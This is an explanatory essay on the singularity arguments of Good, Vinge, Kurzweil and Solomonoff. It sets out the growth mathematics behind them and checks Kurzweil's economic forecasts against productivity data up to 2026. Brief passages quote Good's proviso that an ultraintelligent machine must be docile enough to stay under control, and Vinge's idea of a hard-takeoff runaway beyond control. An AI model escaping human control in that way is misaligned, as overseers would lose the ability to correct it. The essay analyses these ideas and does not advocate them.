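# Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on the singularity, and what economists made of their growth claims

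## Growth curves and the arguments of Good and Vinge

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history, after which technology that improves itself changes the world faster than people can follow or predict. Three writers gave the idea most of its present form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design still better machines, a result he called an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in a 2001 essay and a 2005 book that the rate of technological progress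 grows exponentially, and he based economic forecasts on this claim.

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil described growth differently, though readers often credit all three with predicting hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Good's famous passage has no growth curve, Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", and Kurzweil wrote down the hyperbolic equation but then preferred a different one. The difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth is large to an economist, because rich economies already grow roughly exponentially. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, and no year on that curve differs in kind from any other. A growth curve produces a break in history only if the percentage rate itself rises, and how fast it rises determines whether the curve only gets steeper or reaches infinity on a finite date.

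### Three curves from one example

Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and each is twice as capable as the one before. If capability starts at 1, it is 2ⁿ after n generations. The time each design takes is still unspecified.

If every design takes one year, capability doubles every year. This is exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate is constant and each doubling takes the same time.

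Suppose instead that the first design takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first n generations then take 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n years. That sum has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, roughly as ln n + 0.58. The machines therefore complete about 0.56·eᵗ generations by year t, and capability is about 2 raised to that number. This is called double exponential growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate also rises exponentially, but capability is finite at every date.

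If each design takes half as long as the one before (2 years, 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, and so on), the total time converges to four years. After n generations, 4/2ⁿ years remain before year 4. Since capability is 2ⁿ, capability at time t equals 4/(T − t), with T = 4. This curve is a hyperbola, and the model gives no value for capability at year 4 or later.

| Generation | Capability | Finished, if each design takes 1 year | Finished, if designs take 1, 1/2, 1/3 … years | Finished, if designs take 2, 1, 1/2 … years |
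|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | year 1 | year 1 | year 2 |
| 3 | 8 | year 3 | year 1.83 | year 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | year 10 | year 2.93 | a day and a half before year 4 |
| 20 | about a million | year 20 | year 3.60 | two minutes before year 4 |
| 30 | about a billion | year 30 | year 3.99 | a tenth of a second before year 4 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | year 100 | year 5.19 | before year 4 |

With these starting values, the hyperbola stays below even the plain exponential for the first three years and eight months, and it overtakes the double exponential only in the last tenth of a second. Someone living on the early part of the curve would see nothing alarming. Hyperbolic growth differs from the other two because it reaches infinity at a finite date, not because it is always faster.

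Economists write the general case as dA/dt = k·A^(1+φ), where A is the level of technology, k is a constant and φ is the returns parameter. In the halving example, a machine with twice the capability designs its successor in half the time, so φ is 1. For any φ above zero the curve is hyperbolic, and if A starts at 1 it becomes infinite at T = 1/(kφ). Even with φ at 0.1, each design takes 93% as long as the previous one, so the whole infinite sequence takes about fifteen times as long as the first design. At φ = 0 growth is exponential, and below zero each doubling takes longer than the last. The double exponential eventually grows faster than the curve for φ = 0 but slower than the curve for any positive φ, because its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capability. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later classified the double exponential as a Type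 I growth explosion and the hyperbola as Type II.

The date T is a finite-time singularity, a property of the equation that doesn't require anything real to become infinite. In the halving example, the thirty-first design would take less than a tenth of a second, which leaves no time to build or test anything. If each design takes at least, say, one day for fabrication, hyperbolic growth ends at the eleventh generation. Capability then doubles once a day, which is exponential growth, though at a rate no economy has come near.

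### Good's argument, premise by premise

Most of Good's paper concerns the brain. He wanted to explain thought with a "subassembly" theory, a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons act together as units, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Good based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and completed the final amended version in May 1964, according to a note in the paper reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He describes the intelligence explosion in a few sentences, which Vinge later quoted in his essay.

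Good begins his argument by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beats everyone at mathematics but fails at persuasion does not meet this definition.

Good's next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Together with his definition, this implies that an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person does. Good concludes that it could design even better machines, but the argument has a gap. His definition compares the machine with any single man, and no single man would have built it. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of the thousands of engineers, with their laboratories and suppliers, who together produced it. The obvious way to close the gap is to run many copies of the machine, but the argument then depends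 on their cost, which Good does not mention in the passage.

Good thought an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates this step as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Such a chain leads to an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly and the design times do not lengthen enough to cancel them. If the second machine is 50% better than the first, the third 25% better than the second, the fourth 12.5% better than the third, and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none reaches two and a half times the capability of the first. Good may well have thought both conditions obvious, but he gave no argument for either, and his few sentences contain no equation, growth rate or design time. All three curves in the table fit his words, and so does the chain of shrinking gains,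 if one takes "explosion" loosely.

Good infers from the explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". In economic terms, this means that machines take over research, because once they design better than people, human inventors add nothing that the machines could not supply. In the paper's abstract, Good accordingly expects ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He had already concluded in a 1959 report that people would no longer need to work once machines handled the problems of science and technology.

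The paper's section on the value of such machines comes closest to economics. Good granted that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that an ultraintelligent one would cost only about twice as much. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative. The figure is playful, and it is a lump sum with no date attached, so it doesn't imply a rate of growth.

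The uncertain sign is connected to the proviso at the end of Good's famous sentence, that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often leave out these words, as the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does. The passage then reads as a plain promise, although Good made the economic benefit depend on a control problem that he left for the machine to solve.

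Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but hardly weakens his argument about what would happen after such a machine was built, because that argument contains no dates.

### Vinge's runaway

The word "singularity" was in use in this discussion before Good wrote. In a 1958 tribute to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge quotes the remark but thinks von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, which he writes with a capital S. Without it he expects only a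 "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge defines the Singularity in terms of prediction, as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the slides of *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explicitly contrasts this with the mathematical term, drawing an analogy with a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". A person can therefore consistently expect the Singularity in Vinge's sense and deny that any growth curve has a finite-time singularity. Chalmers notes that "singularity" has also become a common name for Good's intelligence explosion.

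Vinge lists four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The second and third belong to what he calls intelligence amplification, which he considers much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suspects that the Internet may reach superhuman intelligence first.

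The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on hardware trends. Computing power had followed a steady upward curve for decades. Extending it, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, four years of that window remain. The date is when an ordinary exponential trend reaches the computing power that a superhuman mind needs, not the T of a hyperbola. The slides of Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* confirm this reading, since they tie the Singularity to exponential hardware growth that continues "at least long enough to create our post-human successors".

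Vinge bases his argument about what happens past the threshold on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run these simulations even faster would make the new era differ from the human past about as much as people differ from animals. Taken alone, this argument implies a single jump in speed. A researcher who works a thousand times faster, and stays at that speed, turns slow exponential growth into fast exponential growth.

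Vinge's runaway comes from his claim, just before the analogy, that progress would itself include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". Design times then shrink from one generation to the next, so growth is not strictly exponential. If they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, the result is a double exponential. If each is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in 2, 1, 1/2, the result is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Vinge does not say how quickly they shrink, so a hyperbolic reading is possible. His picture of all the old rules going "perhaps in the blink of an eye" encourages it, but he wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He probably used "exponential" as most people do, to mean very fast.

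Vinge was not definite about how long the change would take. In 1993 he wondered about the state of the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. By the autumn of 2005 he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. He listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one.

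Vinge expected that, as the Singularity approached, automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs", truly productive work would fall to a steadily smaller elite, and old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. This outcome neither requires nor implies a rising growth rate. Steady exponential improvement in machines could bring it about if they kept taking over tasks from the bottom of the skill range upwards.

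Vinge also described how he might be wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that thinking machines are impractical, or the brain might be a far more powerful computer than people assumed. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants expected hardware equal to the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than usually estimated, in which case the computers of the day fell short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Then, Vinge wrote, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. There would be very powerful hardware but no runaway, and people would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

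In the slides of his 2005 USENIX talk, Vinge expressed this failure as a formula, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware doubles every two years, software then improves by equal steps, which is linear growth. This rule alone is not enough to stop a runaway. If software designs the hardware, becomes one step more effective with each doubling, and needs the same design effort for every doubling, the doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a unit of time and so on, and hardware grows double exponentially. For the curve to flatten, each doubling must also be harder than the last, by enough to outweigh the improvement in software. Vinge's remark about the complexity of design work amounts to this condition, though he did not put it into numbers.

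### Solomonoff's equation

Eight years before Vinge's essay, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a feedback in which AI research speeds up AI research. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* lays out a series of milestones, including a machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields, then machines equal to the whole computer science community, then machines many times beyond it. Solomonoff treated the last step mathematically. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960, but Solomonoff's subject was the feedback in AI research.

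His model has two moving quantities. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as 1. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Society spends money on AI researchers at a constant rate R, so the community grows by the spending times what it buys:

dc/dt = R·x

The community in turn makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the percentage rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers:

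d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In his day, computing costs halved about every four years with a community of size 1, which sets A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Doubling the community reduces the halving time to two years.

To combine the equations, divide the first by the second. Since the second is the same as dx/dt = A·c·x, the division gives dc/dx = R/(A·c), and therefore c·dc = (R/A)·dx. Integrating from the starting point, where both quantities equal 1, gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). Solve this for R·x, put the result back into the first equation, and x disappears:

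dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

If R is zero, the community stays at 1 and computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially. With any positive spending, c grows, and once it is large the squared term dominates. The equation is then close to dc/dt = (A/2)c², whose solution is c = 2/(A(T − t)). This is the hyperbola of the halving example, with a returns parameter of 1, although Solomonoff did not use the word "hyperbolic".

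He gave the time to infinity, T, for three levels of spending, R. At R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices, T is 4.62 years. At R = 0.1 it is 11.11 years, and at R = 0.01 it is 21.51. Integrating the equation gives 4.52, 11.0 and 21.4, so his figures are about a tenth of a year too high. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes T less than five times as long, because after a slow start the feedback accounts for most of the growth.

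To attach calendar dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 and puts the infinity point about eleven years later, around 2036. Like Vinge after him, Solomonoff assumes that technology grows exponentially up to a threshold, but he also gives an equation for what comes next, which Vinge does not.

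Growth is very uneven over the model's eleven years. With R = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its starting size only about six weeks before the infinity point.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such infinities in science usually show that the equations break down near that point. He thought "infinity is a bit high", but that a growth factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely. He added in an afterthought that he might have set the 1985 price of a brain-sized machine too low, by a factor of three to ten. But he also thought he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, since the parts of one large machine can share all their information and so accomplish more than the same number of separate scientists.

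He trusted the rest of the model more than its assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past falls had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. Under his second equation, with a community of 100, the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks, and someone would have to invent the new technology, build the factories and ship the machines in that time.

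## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its economic forecasts

Kurzweil's model has nearly the same form as Solomonoff's, except that in Kurzweil's the resources for improving computing grow at a fixed rate regardless of the cost of computing, so the curve stays finite. He first published the model in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and then with cleaner algebra in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

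### From an exponential to a double exponential

The appendix uses W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing power that a unit of money buys. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, W. In the second, the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power, because engineers use computers to design computers. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution, W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t), is plain exponential growth.

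Kurzweil's data showed something faster. He plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To account for the speed-up he added N, the resources that society spends on computation, and let them grow exponentially too:

N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

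dW/dt = c₂NV

Now dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W. Dividing by W gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)], a double exponential.

The 2001 version of this last step is wrong as printed. Its formula has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²), so the growth rate would rise linearly rather than exponentially. The 2005 derivation fixes this.

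### The hyperbola Kurzweil rejected

Near the end of *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil considers stronger feedback. He notes that if dW/dt = W², knowledge (W) becomes infinite at a finite date (T), and the same happens if dW/dt = W^a for any a above 1. The solution is proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a−1)), which is the general hyperbola with a = 1 + φ, where φ is the returns parameter.

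Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and because the trends to date match a double exponential. The first reason applies equally to his own curve, since a double exponential also eventually passes every finite limit, so finite resources must stop it too. Growth could still follow a hyperbola until resources run short, which is roughly how Solomonoff understood his own equation.

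The appeal to data is better, but the three doubling times cannot show whether growth is hyperbolic or double exponential. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls by the same amount each year until it reaches zero, while on a double exponential it falls by the same percentage each year. Suppose the doubling time was three years in 1930, the middle of Kurzweil's first period, and one year in 2000. The hyperbola through those points gives a doubling time of 2.2 years in 1958, the middle of his second period, and reaches infinity in 2035. The double exponential gives 1.9 years for 1958. Kurzweil's figure for that period is rounded to two years, which is too imprecise to distinguish between the two curves.

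The weakest point in the derivation is N, which Kurzweil's equation treats as a function of time. When he states the law in words, he makes N depend on technology, saying that people deploy greater resources towards the further progress of computation as it becomes more cost-effective. If N rises in proportion to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·W², whose solution is the hyperbola he rejects. Even if a tenfold increase in knowledge raises spending by only a quarter, N grows roughly as W^0.1 and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

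The roboticist Hans Moravec had already noticed this in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He used the same letters, V and W, and assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as W², which produces a singularity. He also got a singularity when he made power an exponential function of knowledge, on the grounds that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. He thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but he still got a singularity after weakening it considerably. Kurzweil also remarks that innovations multiply, and for that reason he calls his linear assumption, V = c₁W, "conservative". But that assumption also prevents a singularity, because it keeps the curve finite.

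Kurzweil also derives double-exponential growth from a network effect. He reasons that when the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, and he estimates that this value grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Applying this to knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which is again double exponential. He rejects the rule of Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, that a network's total value grows with the square of its size. Under that rule, the extra term would be W² and the curve would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil's conclusion that growth stays finite therefore depends here on a rough estimate of what users gain from a larger network.

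### What "doubling every decade" means

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. Readers sometimes mistakenly take this to mean that each step takes half as long as the last. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, starts from Kurzweil's statements that the next twentieth century's worth of progress would take fourteen years and the one after that seven. He continues the halving for fifteen rounds, until a century of change takes about eight hours, and calls the result absurd. That sequence is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity after 28 years, and does not follow from a rate that doubles every decade.

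To see why, measure progress in years at the pace of 2000. If the pace doubles every ten years, the progress made by year t is (10/ln 2)·(2^(t/10) − 1). Setting this equal to 20, 40, 60 and so on gives the time each block of twenty years' progress takes:

| Block of 20 years' progress | Pace doubles every decade | Each block takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.5 years | 14 years |
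| 2nd | 6.6 years | 7 years |
| 3rd | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 3.4 years | 1.75 years |
| 10th | 1.4 years | 10 days |
| 15th | 11 months | 7.5 hours |
| All 15 together | 44.5 years | just under 28 years |

The first two blocks look like halving, which explains the misreading. After that, the times shrink roughly as 1/n, and their sum grows without limit.

Kurzweil's arithmetic slightly overstates progress. He expects 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, with the first 100 coming within 25 years. Both figures follow if progress throughout each decade runs at the pace reached at the decade's end. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 take 30 years.

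A second ambiguity matters more for economics. Kurzweil moves between claiming that the amount of progress made each year doubles every decade and claiming that the growth rate doubles every decade. Under the first claim, total progress ends up growing at a constant rate of about 7% a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, and an economy growing at a steady 2% also adds more each year than the year before. The second claim is far stronger, because the growth rate itself keeps rising.

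### The computing forecast in 2026

For computing, Kurzweil gave a formula that anyone can check. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 10⁻⁵ for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. It reaches 10¹⁶, his 2005 estimate for a human brain, in 2023. For the start of 2026 it gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, and the figure is then doubling every ten and a half months.

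Actual chips are well behind Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* combines sales and prices for 24 kinds of AI chip. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on them bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). That means $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second, some 600 times less than the curve predicts. Kurzweil's formula passed 1.8 × 10¹⁴ in 2017. The most cost-effective chip in the dataset, Google's TPU v6e, falls short of the curve by a factor of about 250.

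The comparison is fair to Kurzweil, who assumed that calculations after 2000 would be of the cheap kind that neural networks need. He counted in the dollars of his day, but inflation since then explains less than a factor of two, and Epoch AI's figures favour him by leaving out the cost of the rest of the computer that a chip needs. Epoch AI also estimate that computing per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil saw it doubling every year in 2001, so the acceleration at the centre of his law has not continued in the technology he measured most carefully. At this pace, $1,000 will buy the equivalent of a human brain's computing power, by his estimate, at about the end of 2035.

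Chips are only part of the cost of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year, through better algorithms and market forces as well as hardware. Kurzweil included algorithms in W, and on this measure AI has become cheaper much faster than computing does on his curve. But the price of a fixed result is not the same measure as calculations per second, and the data cover too few years to show whether the decline is speeding up.

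### The economic forecasts

Kurzweil's economic forecasts also depend on better technology leading to faster growth in output. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the economy's growth rate was itself growing exponentially, but that this effect had been too small to notice until the 1990s. As evidence he cited labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which had grown 1.6% a year until 1994, then 2.4%, and then at an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He expected recessions to become shallow and short, and the underlying rate of growth to keep doubling "approximately every decade".

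Kurzweil's computing curve does not support the pace of his economic forecast. The percentage growth rate in his computing formula doubles every 57 years. For the forecast to come true, the growth rate of the whole economy, including haircuts and house-building, would have to rise nearly six times as fast as that of computing.

Kurzweil thought investors had missed all this. If they replaced their linear outlook with his, he wrote, share prices would triple, adding $40 trillion to markets then worth about $20 trillion. He attributed the tripling to his models but did not show the calculation. It is hard to see how the models could produce that figure, because shares would have infinite value if profits permanently grew faster than investors' discount rate. He expected prices to climb over the next several years as people accepted his view, but the S&P 500 index of US shares fell for most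 of the next two years and did not reach three times its January 2001 level until 2021.

Kurzweil was harsher about Social Security, the US public pension system. By his account, its planners assumed that growth would stay at 3.5% a year for fifty years. He called such assumptions "incredibly naïve" and the models "entirely linear". But growth at a fixed percentage is exponential, as he explains elsewhere in the same essay. The planners had left out only his claim that the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

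Kurzweil's 2005 book gave no growth forecast, so the economist Arnold Kling derived one in *Kurzweilomics* (2005). He started with productivity growth of 3.5% a year for the decade to 2005 and doubled the rate each decade, to 7% for the decade to 2015 and 14% for the decade to 2025. At those rates, productivity would rise more than sevenfold in twenty years, and average income would rise from $35,000 to over $250,000 per person in 2005 purchasing power. Kling presented this as his own inference, but it follows closely from what Kurzweil had written in 2001.

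### The record to 2026

US productivity has grown far more slowly than Kling's 14% a year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity in nonfarm businesses grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. The later rate equals the average since 1947. Together, the two rates imply a gain of about 37% in eighteen and a half years. At 14% a year, that gain would have taken less than two and a half years. In the Bureau's March release, the best of the latest five years was 2024, when productivity grew 3.0%, and the worst was 2022, when it fell 1.5%.

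In the latest quarter, July to September 2026, US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1% over the full year to that quarter. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Productivity grew at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, close to the 5.3% that impressed Kurzweil in 2000, but growth was below 2% in each of the next three quarters.

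Income per person has fallen even further short of the forecast. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), puts real output per head at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now. The first figure appears to be in 2005 prices and the second in later, higher ones, so comparing them overstates the gain. Even so, a rise of 59% would take Kling's $35,000 only to about $56,000. FAI also found that total output grew faster than 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, early in the housing bubble, and 2021, after the pandemic recession. The recession that began at the end of 2007 was deep and long.

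The result does not depend on Kling's high starting point. Starting from 2%, the doubling rule gives growth of 4% and then 8%, which more than triples productivity in twenty years. The Social Security trustees' assumption has been much closer. Kling reported that they assumed productivity growth of 1.6% a year, and nonfarm productivity growth has averaged 1.7% since the end of 2007, though the trustees' measure covers the whole economy. In contrast to Kurzweil, the economist Robert Gordon (2014) forecast in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* that productivity would grow by only 1.3% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007. His forecast has so far been too low by a fraction of a percentage point, while Kling's figure for the second decade is about twelve points too high.

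When Kling announced his essay on the blog Econlib (2005), he asked how anyone would recognise the path to much higher growth before it was nearly complete. That is difficult if growth is hyperbolic, but a growth rate that doubles every decade is easier to test, because it should have been obvious by 2015. A commenter, Barkley Rosser, pointed to the probable flaw, which is that innovation can double without productivity growth doubling. Patents had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had barely changed, as one would expect if each additional invention adds less to output.

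### Are the statistics wrong?

Kurzweil answers that official figures miss much of the progress. In 2001 he cited an estimate by the economists Mark Bils and Pete Klenow that the quality of existing goods had improved by 1.5% a year, while official price statistics allowed for 0.5%. On that estimate, growth would be at least one percentage point higher than reported.

Even if he was right, adding a point to every year raises productivity growth since 2007 from 1.7% to 2.7% but does not make it accelerate. For the doubling rule to hold, the error would have to reach about twelve points a year by the decade to 2025. The economist John Cochrane (2016), in *Gordon on Growth*, thinks GDP suits "steel per worker" and measures information and health much more poorly, but he adds that this already distorts long-term comparisons. If earlier growth was understated too, correcting the whole record would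 do less to set recent decades apart.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which FAI quote at length, Kurzweil concedes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls this a puzzle. He writes that several trillion dollars of the economy appear to be "missing", largely because GDP does not count the rising value of information products, many of them free. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid $3.1 million for the computer he used as a student, all of which counted toward GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars.

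However, people don't value a phone as much as hundreds of thousands of mainframes. As FAI note, each further tenfold increase in computing power is probably worth less to its owner than the one before. Kurzweil's better argument is based on the time people spend on free services. Someone who could earn $20 mowing a lawn but watches TikTok instead must value the videos at $20 or more. Pricing time at the minimum wage, he estimates that social media give Americans over $1 trillion of benefit a year, while only $36 billion of advertising appears in GDP.

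A trillion dollars is about $3,000 per American, while Kling's forecast missed by nearly $200,000 per person. The trillion-dollar estimate is also too high as a measure of progress, because it includes the value of every hour online without subtracting the value of what people did with that hour before, such as watching television in 1975, which was also mostly uncounted leisure.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson give a more careful version of the argument that applies directly to AI. Firms must reorganise and train their staff to benefit from the technology. That work resembles investment because it costs money now and pays off later, but most national statistics don't record it as investment. Productivity could therefore look weak while firms adapt, and some of the growth of the 2020s may be hidden this way. The argument gives no reason to expect that the hidden growth is close to twelve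 percentage points a year.

Mismeasurement would also not explain the failure of Kurzweil's other 2001 forecasts, about share prices and Social Security's finances, because these depend on profits and taxable income. FAI make this point about the national debt, noting that benefits that never appear in a transaction cannot be taxed. Kurzweil maintains that AI is arriving roughly on the schedule he gave in 2005. If he is right, his economic forecasts failed because technology raised output less than he expected, not because it advanced too slowly.

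## Growth models in which self-improving machines do or do not cause a singularity

Kurzweil assumed that better machines would make output grow faster, but did not work out how. Economists have since modeled that step, and in their models, whether growth explodes depends on a few numbers that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil mostly left unstated.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation and asked what happens when machines take over the remaining tasks. They introduced the distinction between Type I growth explosions, which stay finite at every date, and Type II explosions, which become infinite by some date. The introduction to the 2019 published version cites Good, Vinge and Kurzweil together for the idea of unbounded growth in finite time. In a later footnote, Aghion and colleagues read Vinge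 as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I event around 2045.

They are right about Kurzweil, who wrote down the hyperbola and rejected it for a double exponential. Their reading of Vinge is doubtful, since he never said how quickly design times would shrink and in 2005 denied that anything had to become infinite. His essay allows a Type II explosion without predicting one. Solomonoff, whom the same footnote cites, did derive one. The claim that Good predicted infinite intelligence in finite time has the least support, because his passage contains no growth curve.

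### How far away the infinity is

In the general equation dA/dt = k·A^(1+φ), technology grows at the percentage rate g = k·A^φ. As A rises, g rises at the rate dg/dt = φ·g², so 1/g falls by φ every year. A becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which takes 1/(φ·g) years, where g is the starting growth rate.

When growth g is 2% a year, 1/g is 50 years, so the finite-time singularity is 50 years away if the returns parameter φ is 1, 100 years if it is 0.5 and 500 years if it is 0.1. Growth reaches 4% halfway to that date and 8% three-quarters of the way. With a small φ, the equation would have to hold unchanged for centuries before growth rose noticeably.

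### Automating production and automating research

In their first example, Aghion and colleagues assume that machines do every task in making goods. Machines then build machines, and output is Y = A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital. If society invests a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, output grows at g + s·A − δ, where g is now the steady growth rate of technology. Since A rises exponentially, the growth rate of output does too.

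Suppose investment is 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, technology improves by 2% a year and the capital stock starts at two and a half years' output. Output grows by 5% a year at first, 13% a year after 35 years and 29% a year after 70. This double-exponential growth is a Type I explosion.

Automating research has a stronger effect. In the second example people still make the goods, but machines do all the research:

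dA/dt = K·A^φ

Better technology (A) raises output, which pays for more research machines (K), which improve technology. A would follow the hyperbola again if K kept pace with it, but K eventually grows more slowly, so the proof needs another step. With the constants set to 1, the product of the two growth rates is A^φ. Once A is growing faster than K, its growth rate must exceed A^(φ/2), which is enough for a Type II explosion whenever φ is above zero.

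In a review of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Automating research causes explosive growth only if φ, which measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones, is high enough. Automating production speeds up growth however hard new ideas are to find, because machines can then build more machines.

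### When partial automation is enough

Whether machines must do everything depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one rises to 100, output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2, tenfold with an elasticity of 1, and not quite twofold with an elasticity of 1/2. With an elasticity of 1/2, even raising that input to infinity would only double output.

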